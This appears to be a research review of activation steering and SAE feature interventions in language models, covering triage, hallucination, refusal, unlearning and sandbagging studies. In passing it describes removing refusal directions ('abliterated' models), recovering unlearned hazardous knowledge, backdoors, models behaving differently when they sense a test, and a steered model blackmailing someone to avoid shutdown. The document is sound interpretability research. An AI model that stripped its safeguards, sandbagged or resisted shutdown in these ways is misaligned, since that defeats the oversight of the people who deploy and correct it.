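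There are also reasons to discount the result. The researchers computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They don't report its effect on the 256 harmless cases, so it may have corrected missed hazards by making the model recommend urgent care more often in general. The vector may also partly encode a preference for wording such as "call your doctor", because the researchers used the phrase list to decide which hazards counted as flagged.

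The steering vector also differed from the direction of the near-perfect probe. It separates flagged hazards from missed ones, with an AUROC of 0.814, and its cosine with the direction from harmless cases to hazards was 0.50 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The study therefore never tested whether steering along the direction that detects hazards can correct the answers. Such steering might well have failed, since a probe this accurate must find the hazard signal in most of the missed cases too, and steering would only strengthen a signal that is already there.

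### The SAE that changed nothing

The SAE's zeros, which look like the study's clearest result, may reflect the quality of this particular SAE more than the limits of steering with SAE features. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. By contrast, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for newer Qwen models, uses 50 or 100 active features per token. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes an SAE for the same Qwen 2.5 model with 64 active features per token and 500 million training tokens, about 8,000 times as many.

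The researchers say no ready-made SAE existed for this model, but Neuronpedia hosts one for its layer 11, from *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, a May 2025 project.

Statistical tests linked 3,695 of the features to hazards, more than a fifth of the dictionary. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because any feature sensitive to the difference between the physician's prose and real messages would tend to pass. The choice of target value was also a weak point. If a feature tracks hazards whether or not the model flags them, its value on a missed hazard will already be close to its average on flagged ones, so clamping it to that average will change little.

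Even so, a poor SAE should have changed something, because the intervention passed the activation through the SAE's decoder, and reconstruction error alone usually alters a model's output, as in the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier. Yet no classification changed when the researchers clamped the hazard features, doubled their target values or clamped random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, because information can bypass any single layer. But information cannot bypass the residual stream. Later layers can still counteract a change to it, but it would be surprising if they did so perfectly in every case.

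A software fault that stopped the edit from taking effect would produce the same zeros. Counting how many answers changed in wording would help rule this out, but the paper reports only classifications.

### Facts the model doesn't have

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report an equally complete failure to correct hallucinations, which in their study means wrong answers to trivia questions. They asked seven models, with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, 500 questions and trained probes to predict from the activations which answers would be wrong. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it at the layer where the probe worked best, at the last position before the answer began. They tried three strengths in each direction, up to three standard deviations of the layer's activations.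 No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The probes used as detectors in this study were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted its errors better than the probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, that probability scored 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The experiment therefore shows that weak detectors failed to correct the models' behaviour, but not how a strong one would do.

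As with the SAE, a correction rate of exactly zero is suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B got at least 180 questions wrong. If steering corrected even 5 per cent of wrong answers, the chance of seeing no corrections among 180 would be about one in ten thousand. Roy and colleagues don't say how many answers changed from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't clear how much steering affected the model's answers.

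A more basic problem with the measure of success is that it can include errors caused by missing knowledge. Suppose a model has never learned that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. One of its directions may reliably mark questions it can't answer, but moving along that direction could only change how hesitant or confident the model is, not supply the fact. Many of the errors in this test were probably of this kind, especially in the small models (GPT-2 Small answered only 13 per cent of the questions correctly).

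In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors on facts a model knows from errors on facts it doesn't know. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each trivia question six times. If a model was right every time, they counted the fact as known, then looked for rewordings of the prompt that made the model get it wrong. If it was wrong every time, they counted the fact as unknown. They then steered 48 attention heads along the difference between right and wrong answers, using separate vectors for the two kinds of error. On TriviaQA, which Roy and colleagues also used, steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known facts, but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown facts.

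With realistic prompts, only about a tenth of all errors were on facts the model knew, based on the reported counts. Correcting every one of them would still leave most wrong answers in place. But missing knowledge can't fully explain why steering failed, because steering also failed to correct at least 79 per cent of the errors on known facts. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the triage results either, since Qwen could recommend urgent care and often did.

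For unknown facts, a fairer measure is whether the model declines questions it would get wrong and still answers those it would get right. Roy and colleagues accepted only the correct answer, so a model that switched from a false answer to "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, treat admitting ignorance as preferable to a confident error. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found that steering could change how models responded to questions about unknown entities with little disruption to their other behaviour.

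Correction is easier still when the right response is to produce nothing, because steering doesn't have to supply a missing fact. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports on Whisper, a speech-recognition model that sometimes transcribes words from recordings without speech. Steering 100 SAE features reduced the rate of these false transcriptions from 37 to 11 per cent, while the error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent.

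### Fewer refusals, more inventions

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, measured refusals and found that even this measure can mislead. Earlier work on a small Gemma model had found SAE features that distinguish entities the model knows from ones it doesn't, and had used them to change which questions the model refused. Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

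Steering with the best feature had no effect on the calibration of refusals, meaning how well they match what the model does and doesn't know. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain this, since OpenInterp, Vicentino's own project, lists an SAE for this model with about 65,000 features and 200 million training tokens.

Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations from that of ablating 200 random features, so it was specific to the chosen features. But Claude, another language model, checked the answers for correctness and found that the intervention had made the model invent more. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct answers fell from 8 per cent to zero.

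The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30 to 23 per cent. Someone counting only refusals would have seen the model decline fewer questions about entities it knew, and could have wrongly reported better calibration. Comparing the chosen features with random ones could not have revealed this mistake, because the comparison shows only that the chosen features have an unusual effect, which may be harmful.

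The baseline is strange, though, because the model answers only 8 per cent of questions correctly about entities it supposedly knows. Either the questions are very hard or the model doesn't know the entities in the relevant sense. The result is good evidence that these 200 features affect whether the model invents answers, but weaker evidence about whether refusals could be calibrated on questions the model can answer.

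### A perfect detector that pushes the wrong way

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is, and counted how often it refused to make up an answer. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the average activations for real and invented entities also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made refusals rarer. Amplifying an SAE feature that was active on 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones left refusals unchanged, even at 50 times.

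The direction for refusal itself came from the output matrix, which holds a vector for every token the model can write. It was the average vector for openings such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average for openings such as "The" and "Yes". Its cosine with the difference-of-means detector was −0.06, so the two were almost perpendicular. A second detector, built from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris", had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction.

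Galeone and colleagues also looked at how the second detector affects the next word. The activation's component along the detector's direction lowered the scores of refusal words and raised the score of "The", which often begins an invented answer. Removing this component hardly changed the prediction, because the model was about 99 per cent likely to copy the start of the name "Norlandia". The activation contained the information that the place didn't exist, but the last step of the computation made little use of it.

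They then rotated the second detector by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and steered the model with the result. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent on obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent on plausible fabrications such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

It isn't clear that the rotation was responsible, because on these harder questions the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated detector produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18. The safer conclusion is that a direction built from output words can produce refusals, while a detector built from activations can identify the same cases perfectly and still push the model away from refusing.

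Other detectors do change the behaviour they detect. In the same model, one direction detected whether the output would contain unwanted formatting marks, and adding it removed them. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes a difference-of-means direction that detected deception in four models with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.97. Adding it to the models' activations made the models more honest.

Galeone and colleagues show that the angle between two directions can't predict which detectors will work. Their two detectors of invented entities were nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single "detection direction" to compare with a steering direction. For formatting, the cosine between an activation-based detector and the steering direction was also close to chance, although formatting was easy to control. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found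 that probes for human values were no closer than random vectors to the directions that steer those values. Given Galeone and colleagues' result, this doesn't mean the values are hard to steer.

### A bad direction or a bad intervention?

Basu, Roy and Vicentino each chose where to intervene largely by how well a layer or feature detected something, but the best detector may be the wrong place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three multimodal models and found that steering tends to work best before the layer where probes perform best. Its explanation is that an intervention needs a stable representation and enough remaining layers to act on it. One of the three models did not fit the formula derived from this explanation.

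The best method for finding a direction can also differ between detection and steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression detected deception best, while the difference of means had the largest effect on an internal measure of steering. Even with the difference of means, the behaviour a judge could see in the text hardly changed.

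A failure to correct the behaviour has two possible explanations, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge their data can't separate. The direction may have no useful causal effect on the behaviour, or it may have one that the experiment missed by intervening at the wrong layer, position or strength. The experiment lacked a positive control, an intervention at the same place that is known to work.

A decisive version of the triage experiment would start with hazards that the model flags under one wording of the instructions and misses under another, since the model can clearly give the right answer in these cases. The researchers would use half of the cases to build the vectors and the other half to test them. At each of several layers, they would steer separately with the probe's direction, a vector trained to make the model flag hazards, and many random directions of the same length. People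 would check the answers for corrected misses, lost detections and false alarms on harmless cases. The researchers would also count the answers whose wording changed, to confirm that each edit had taken effect.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The trained vector corrects misses, but the probe's direction does no better than random ones at any layer | The probe's direction is not a useful control |
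| Neither the trained vector nor the probe's direction corrects misses | The intervention is unsuitable, and the test says little about the direction |
| The probe's direction works, but only at an earlier layer | Choosing the layer by detection score was the mistake |
| Random directions correct as many misses | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Misses fall, but false alarms rise just as much | The vector makes the model more cautious without improving its judgement |

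If the researchers used SAE features instead of a probe, they should choose the random features from those active on the same cases. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) made this comparison on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8 per cent of tests for its most responsive group of selected features, compared with 46.6 per cent for random active features.

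The researchers could also ablate the probe's direction in cases where the model normally flags a hazard, again with random directions for comparison. If the flags disappeared only when the probe's direction was ablated, the model normally uses that direction to flag hazards, even if adding more of it can't make the model flag a hazard it missed.

Galeone and colleagues came closest to this design. A perfect detector pushed their model the wrong way, but another vector produced refusals in the same model, so the detector didn't fail because refusals were impossible to steer. Basu and colleagues' best vector is a weaker positive control because they never compared it with the probe's own direction. Roy and colleagues had no working intervention, and the only strong effect Vicentino found made the answers worse.

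## Where have feature interventions worked, and what evidence stood behind them?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a set of two-option questions perfectly, but it gets about half of them wrong if the user first mentions wanting to use the answer to do harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) restored most of the right answers by suppressing a single feature, as described in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. The evidence is unusually good because they also worked out how the feature produces the wrong answers.

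### A refusal feature that misdirects attention

Goel and colleagues paired each of 129 questions with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all 129 correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1 per cent) with them. Suppressing a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" raised the number to 120 (93 per cent). Guessing gives 50 per cent, so an intervention that only scrambled the answers would have left the score roughly unchanged.

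They also tested two other explanations and found evidence against both. The harmful framing did not seem to change which answer the model represents as true, since a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of the questions. A late layer also did not seem to be flipping a correct choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads, which select earlier tokens to read from, attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. Under a harmful framing, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error arose before any late layer could flip the answer.

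A feature can interfere with a head because of the way the head chooses what to read. Apart from a constant, the score that determines how much token i reads from an earlier token j is

score = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the activations at the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are matrices of the head's weights. Each activation is roughly a sum of features multiplied by their directions, so the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

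score ≈ Σ f_a(i) · f_b(j) · [(W_Q d_a) · (W_K d_b)]

The number in square brackets depends only on the weights. If it is positive, feature a at the reading token draws attention to tokens where feature b is active, and if it is negative, feature a pushes attention away from them. A feature for needing a multiple-choice answer draws attention to tokens with the "correct answer" feature, which is how the head normally finds the right option. The "refuse and redirect" feature pushes attention away from tokens with a "harm detection" feature, and their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

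Goel and colleagues found no notable interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer", so the "refuse and redirect" feature doesn't seem to act against correct answers as such. It turns attention away from whatever looks harmful. When a user has announced a harmful plan, that is presumably the option that would help with the plan.

If this is right, making the wrong option look harmful should also help, and amplifying the harm feature on that option did raise accuracy, to 81 per cent. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" only where some middle-layer heads compute their queries (W_Q x_i) worked as well as suppressing it generally. However, suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, which fits the explanation less well. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may combine signs of harm from several features and layers. They also found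 that parts of the activation outside their dictionary interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they don't yet understand.

The researchers present the work as preliminary, and they don't report steering with a random direction of the same strength. That matters less than usual here, because a random direction is very unlikely to raise a model's accuracy from 48 to 93 per cent on two-option questions. They also don't report how suppressing the feature affects other requests, which is a bigger problem. They found signs of a similar mechanism when the model declines to diagnose symptoms or write a fake invoice, so suppressing the feature might weaken refusals that a developer wants to keep. Even on the test questions, the steered model gives correct answers to people who have said they will misuse them. The experiment is strong evidence about what the feature does, but nobody would deploy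 the intervention as a safety measure.

### Personas and awareness of tests

In its 2025 work on "persona" features, OpenAI looked for SAE features that could explain emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. The researchers compared feature activity before and after such training, then tested features that had become more active by steering with them. The feature with the clearest effect, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was active on text about morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them.

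Two versions of one model can read the same prompts, so comparing them avoids many of the confounders that affect comparisons between two sets of texts. A feature can still become more active as a by-product of the training without causing the bad behaviour. The steering experiments tested for this in both directions. The name "toxic persona" summarised the evidence and played little part in selecting the feature.

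In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a suppression experiment to check other safety tests. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on noticing this. The auditors suppressed internal representations associated with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and compared the effects with those of suppressing random SAE features. The model voiced its suspicions less often and, in some scenarios, misbehaved more.

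The comparison with random features is essential because a disturbance that made the model less capable could also make it less observant and less careful. An effect larger than that of random features is evidence that evaluation awareness had been holding back some misconduct. It doesn't prove that the steered model believed the scenarios were real, because a model can stop mentioning a suspicion and still act on it. The auditors also had an easier task than correcting behaviour, since they only needed to learn whether their earlier results depended on evaluation awareness, without having to produce a usable model.

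### More refusals and lower test scores

Refusal was one of the first safety behaviours that researchers could both strengthen and weaken by intervening inside a model. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used the difference-of-means method on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that controlled refusal in many open chat models. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The method produced several candidate directions from a correlational contrast, but the researchers chose among them by testing each as an intervention.

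In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues used a similar two-stage process to select SAE features. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and recorded which features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Fewer than 100 of the SAE's 24,576 features met this condition. They then clamped candidates to 12, which was high enough to change the model's text, and counted refusals on 250 prompts from the Wild Guard test. Only some of the features increased refusals, although all had been active during the same refusal. Without needing an auto-label, they chose feature 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect.

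The next table gives the results in per cent. The refusal columns are from Wild Guard. The attacks are conversations that lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
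| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The feature clearly controls refusal. The effect also extends to the attacks, which weren't used to select the feature, so it isn't just a result of choosing the best feature on 250 prompts. But clamping didn't make the model better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Without steering, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. With the feature clamped at 10, the difference was 50 points, and at 12 it was 28. The clamp acts on every prompt alike, as steering did in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

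Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) can't explain the loss of accuracy, because the model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that refusal features are entangled with general abilities. Holding any feature, not just this one, at such a high value on every token might also lower accuracy.

The system prompt stopped slightly more attacks than the stronger clamp, with almost no loss of accuracy. But on XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions with alarming words such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the model refused 55 per cent of the safe questions with the prompt, 36 per cent with the clamp at 10, and 22 per cent when unmodified.

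### Edits meant to last

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues deleted features to stop a classifier from using gender as a spurious cue. They had trained it to tell the biographies of professors from those of nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could do well by detecting gender. They used attribution to find the features that contributed most to the classifier's output, read through that short list, and deleted the features that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then did much better on biographies in which gender no longer predicted the job, and retraining it without those features improved it further.

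Human judgement of what each feature meant was central to this success, which makes it an exception to the run of failures with labelled features. It helped that attribution had already removed features with little influence on the output, so the list was less likely to include by-products. It also helped that the labels only had to be right about inputs. The aim was to stop the classifier from using information about gender, and a feature that detects gendered words carries that information whatever else it does. The test set was also well chosen, because it separated two properties that had always occurred together in training.

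People have used the refusal direction to make lasting edits on a much larger scale. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. This demand suggests that the edit does what its users want, but it is little evidence about side effects.

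Harabor and colleagues had less success with their own attempt to correct models by steering. They tested steering on 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters, each with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A probe direction built from six general questions about the model was no better than random directions at switching the backdoor off. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know its trigger.

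Unlearning is a lasting edit that retrains a model to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, while leaving its other abilities alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) concluded that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

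Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model to choose A, B, C or D on questions about the hazardous subject. On 1,987 cybersecurity questions, some unlearned models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the texts of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

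That comparison could overstate how much knowledge remains in a model, because the wording of an answer can reveal that it is right. Interventions provided better evidence. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. The questions and answers were the same before and after, so clues in the wording can't explain the increase.

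Shone and Dunlap found two main ways that unlearning methods hide knowledge. In one, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation. In the other, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, but later layers suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR worked in the second way, by raising the activity of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test relied on the trigger-like mechanism, so a developer who chose a method by its test score would have tended to pick one that hides the knowledge.

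An edit that only hides knowledge may still stop casual misuse, but it protects much less against an attacker who has the weights. 新智元 cites a 2024 result by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. The models' accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level on other facts that could not be inferred from the retraining data.

### Prompts, supervised directions and neurons

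A feature can pass a causal test and still be a worse tool than a written instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the benchmark that Arad and colleagues later used to test their filter. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models and tried to make the models write about each concept while carrying out ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

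score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. A response that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" would therefore score 0, however well it expressed the concept.

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. The difference of means did better than SAE features at steering and detecting concepts. Among the methods that changed activations, only ReFT-r1 could compete with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn one direction for both steering and detection from labelled examples.

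The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage. Its concepts were the labels of SAE features, so when a label was wrong, the benchmark counted the feature's failure to match it as a steering failure. The supervised methods also had 144 training examples for each concept. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues added a version that used these examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, measured by AUROC, but the best detector may not steer well. Arad and colleagues' filter selects features by their effect on the output, but even with it, SAEs performed well below prompting.

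Prompting is therefore the obvious baseline for any feature a developer plans to use as a control. In the sandbagging study too, adding one sentence to the prompt recovered far more accuracy than intervening on any feature. Internal interventions are more useful when an instruction wouldn't work. Telling a model to ignore its suspicion that it is being tested would draw attention to the test, and users can sometimes persuade a model to disregard its instructions.

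Neurons, which need no extra training, have recently become a more serious alternative to SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier researchers found neurons confusing partly because they looked only at what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream, so researchers can also examine what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" to answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when it is active and doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

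Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by combining the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions, and a readout of their outputs. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. The same neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This result looks very different from Huang and colleagues' 2023 finding that neurons chosen by confident labels did little better than random ones. The labels in that study described only inputs, and adding information about outputs is a plausible reason for the improvement. But the models and tasks also differed, and Huang and colleagues patched the neurons instead of steering with them.

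### Predicting which features will steer

Testing every candidate feature at several strengths is slow, so several groups in 2026 looked for ways to predict which features would work. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, begin with two features that are both active on the word "green" and promote words for green. When they asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connects mostly to later features for web colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

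They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one, and the score was

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. With only the texts that most activate each feature, which is the evidence behind most auto-labels, the score was 0.457. Adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.446. Adding the later features that each one connects to as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of four, that means moving the right feature from an average rank of about 2.4 to about 2.1, when random ranking would give 2.5. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are few. The more striking result is that top examples alone were hardly better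 than chance at telling these features apart.

In a safety test, the same method picked out one of several features related to desperation. The scenario gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Most of the features connected to later features about discussing desperation, and only one seemed to connect to features about acting on it. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail, and amplifying the others had no effect. The other desperation features are a better comparison than random directions because they share the same topic but connect to different later features. This is a single case, and the model usually recognises the scenario as a test.

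In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the smallest steering strength at which a feature raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Their predictor was how similar the feature's direction is to those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE. Features in crowded regions, where this similarity is high, tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B but −0.288 at the same layer number in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deepest layer they tested in the smaller model. Predicting whether a strength of 3 would be enough gave AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.82. All the features had already passed a check that they affect the output, so these results don't show how well crowding would screen a whole dictionary.

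Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded features are easy to steer because steering one also pushes the model along neighbouring features. If two directions have a cosine of c, adding α times the first also pushes the model by about αc along the second. With a cosine of 0.4, a push of 5 along one feature also pushes the model by about 2 along its neighbour. Some of those neighbours may affect things the developer wanted to leave alone, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects.

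*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict steering side effects in advance for 300 features in each of four models. It measured whether a feature changes the logits in a consistent direction across contexts, and how many later features it disturbs for a given size of effect. Predictions from a feature's geometry, its activity and the words it promotes did better than predictions from how often or how strongly it is active. When tested on new text, features selected using these predictions did better on both measures in GPT-2 Small, but only on consistency in Pythia-70M and only on disturbance in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to fit the method again for each one. The tests applied a small intervention at one token of Wikipedia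 text, so they don't show that the method can predict whether a steered chat model will start refusing harmless requests.

A simpler way to improve selection is to add features similar to the highest-scoring ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with the 100 features that best distinguished two sets of texts, then replaced the lower-ranked half with random picks from further down the list. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the original. Liu and colleagues argue that an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features and that a ranking finds only some of them. Adding each top feature's close neighbours improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons they report, by an average of about 1.4 percentage points.

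### What the successes had that the failures lacked

The harm-pressure and sandbagging studies allow a rough comparison of two ways to choose features. In both, a model withheld correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and researchers steered with single features to recover them. The sandbagging study chose features by their labels, and steering with the best one left accuracy barely above chance. In the harm-pressure study, Goel and colleagues found a feature by tracing what kept the model from reading the right option, and steering with it recovered 58 of the 67 lost answers. The studies also differed in why the model withheld answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so without instructions in the harm-pressure study, whereas a prompt told Llama to fail in the sandbagging study. Behaviour learned in training may depend more on a single feature than following an unusual instruction does.

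In the other successes, researchers also tested what features did before choosing among them. OpenAI steered with its candidate persona features before deciding which mattered, and O'Brien and colleagues clamped features one at a time and counted refusals. In the lying experiments, by contrast, DeLeeuw and colleagues started from labels about deception, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso started from features that separated honest from dishonest answers. Several of the successful interventions also switched on or off something the model could already do, such as refusing a request. Making a model honest in a game that rewards lying is a less well-defined task, and a single feature may not be enough.

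Choosing features by their effects isn't always necessary. Marks and colleagues relied on people reading the features, although attribution had narrowed the list first. Choosing by effect also doesn't guarantee a useful control. Feature 22373 passed its causal test, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy on general knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues clamped the feature to 12. Selecting a feature because it steers and then reporting that it steers is also somewhat circular, so the multi-turn attacks are better evidence for that feature than the prompts used to find it.

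A steering effect tested at one strength may not hold at another, or when a second feature is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. He designed these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often ordinary features do. Still, a developer who changes a feature's strength or combines it with another feature needs to run the tests again.

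## How can a steering experiment mislead?

A typical steering experiment changes one feature at one strength, counts how often some behaviour appears, and compares the count with the unsteered model's. Any of these choices can make a wrong label look right or a right one look wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who traced the philosophical vocabulary of small chat models to labelled features, propose testing a grid of conditions, of which the typical experiment covers only one. The grid includes steering a single feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the model by the same amount, each at negative and positive strengths.

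### One feature at several strengths

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most often opened by denying personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. Strength is the length of the vector added to the activation, and the activation has an average length of about 1,577. Diversity is the share of distinct words in an answer, relative to the unsteered model.

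| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Word diversity | Answers a standard detector flags as broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 0% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 2.1% |

A developer who tested a "disclaimer" feature only at −1,000 would see disclaimers almost vanish and conclude that the label was right. Another who tested only +1,000 would see that amplifying the feature removes every disclaimer, and conclude that the label was wrong. Both results are weak evidence about the label because the text is badly damaged at both settings. At −500, where the answers are nearly as varied as usual, disclaimers fall only modestly.

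At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, describing itself in one answer as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only near its ordinary range. The evidence from Qwen is mixed, since only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of recycled phrases. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. Suppressing a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, while the text stayed as varied as normal. The model also spoke as "we" in all 36 answers, compared with two before.

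The surprising result may be partly due to the original Qwen label. When the researchers showed Claude the texts that activated the feature most, without the label, Claude described introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. A contemplative voice is much less surprising from a feature described that way.

Testing a range of steering strengths exposes the problem if someone checks the text at each one. Another Qwen feature, for metaphysical questions, also seemed to work as a switch. At the highest strength, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary fell from 48.6 to 1.4 per cent, but 88.9 per cent of the answers at that strength were word loops or similar nonsense.

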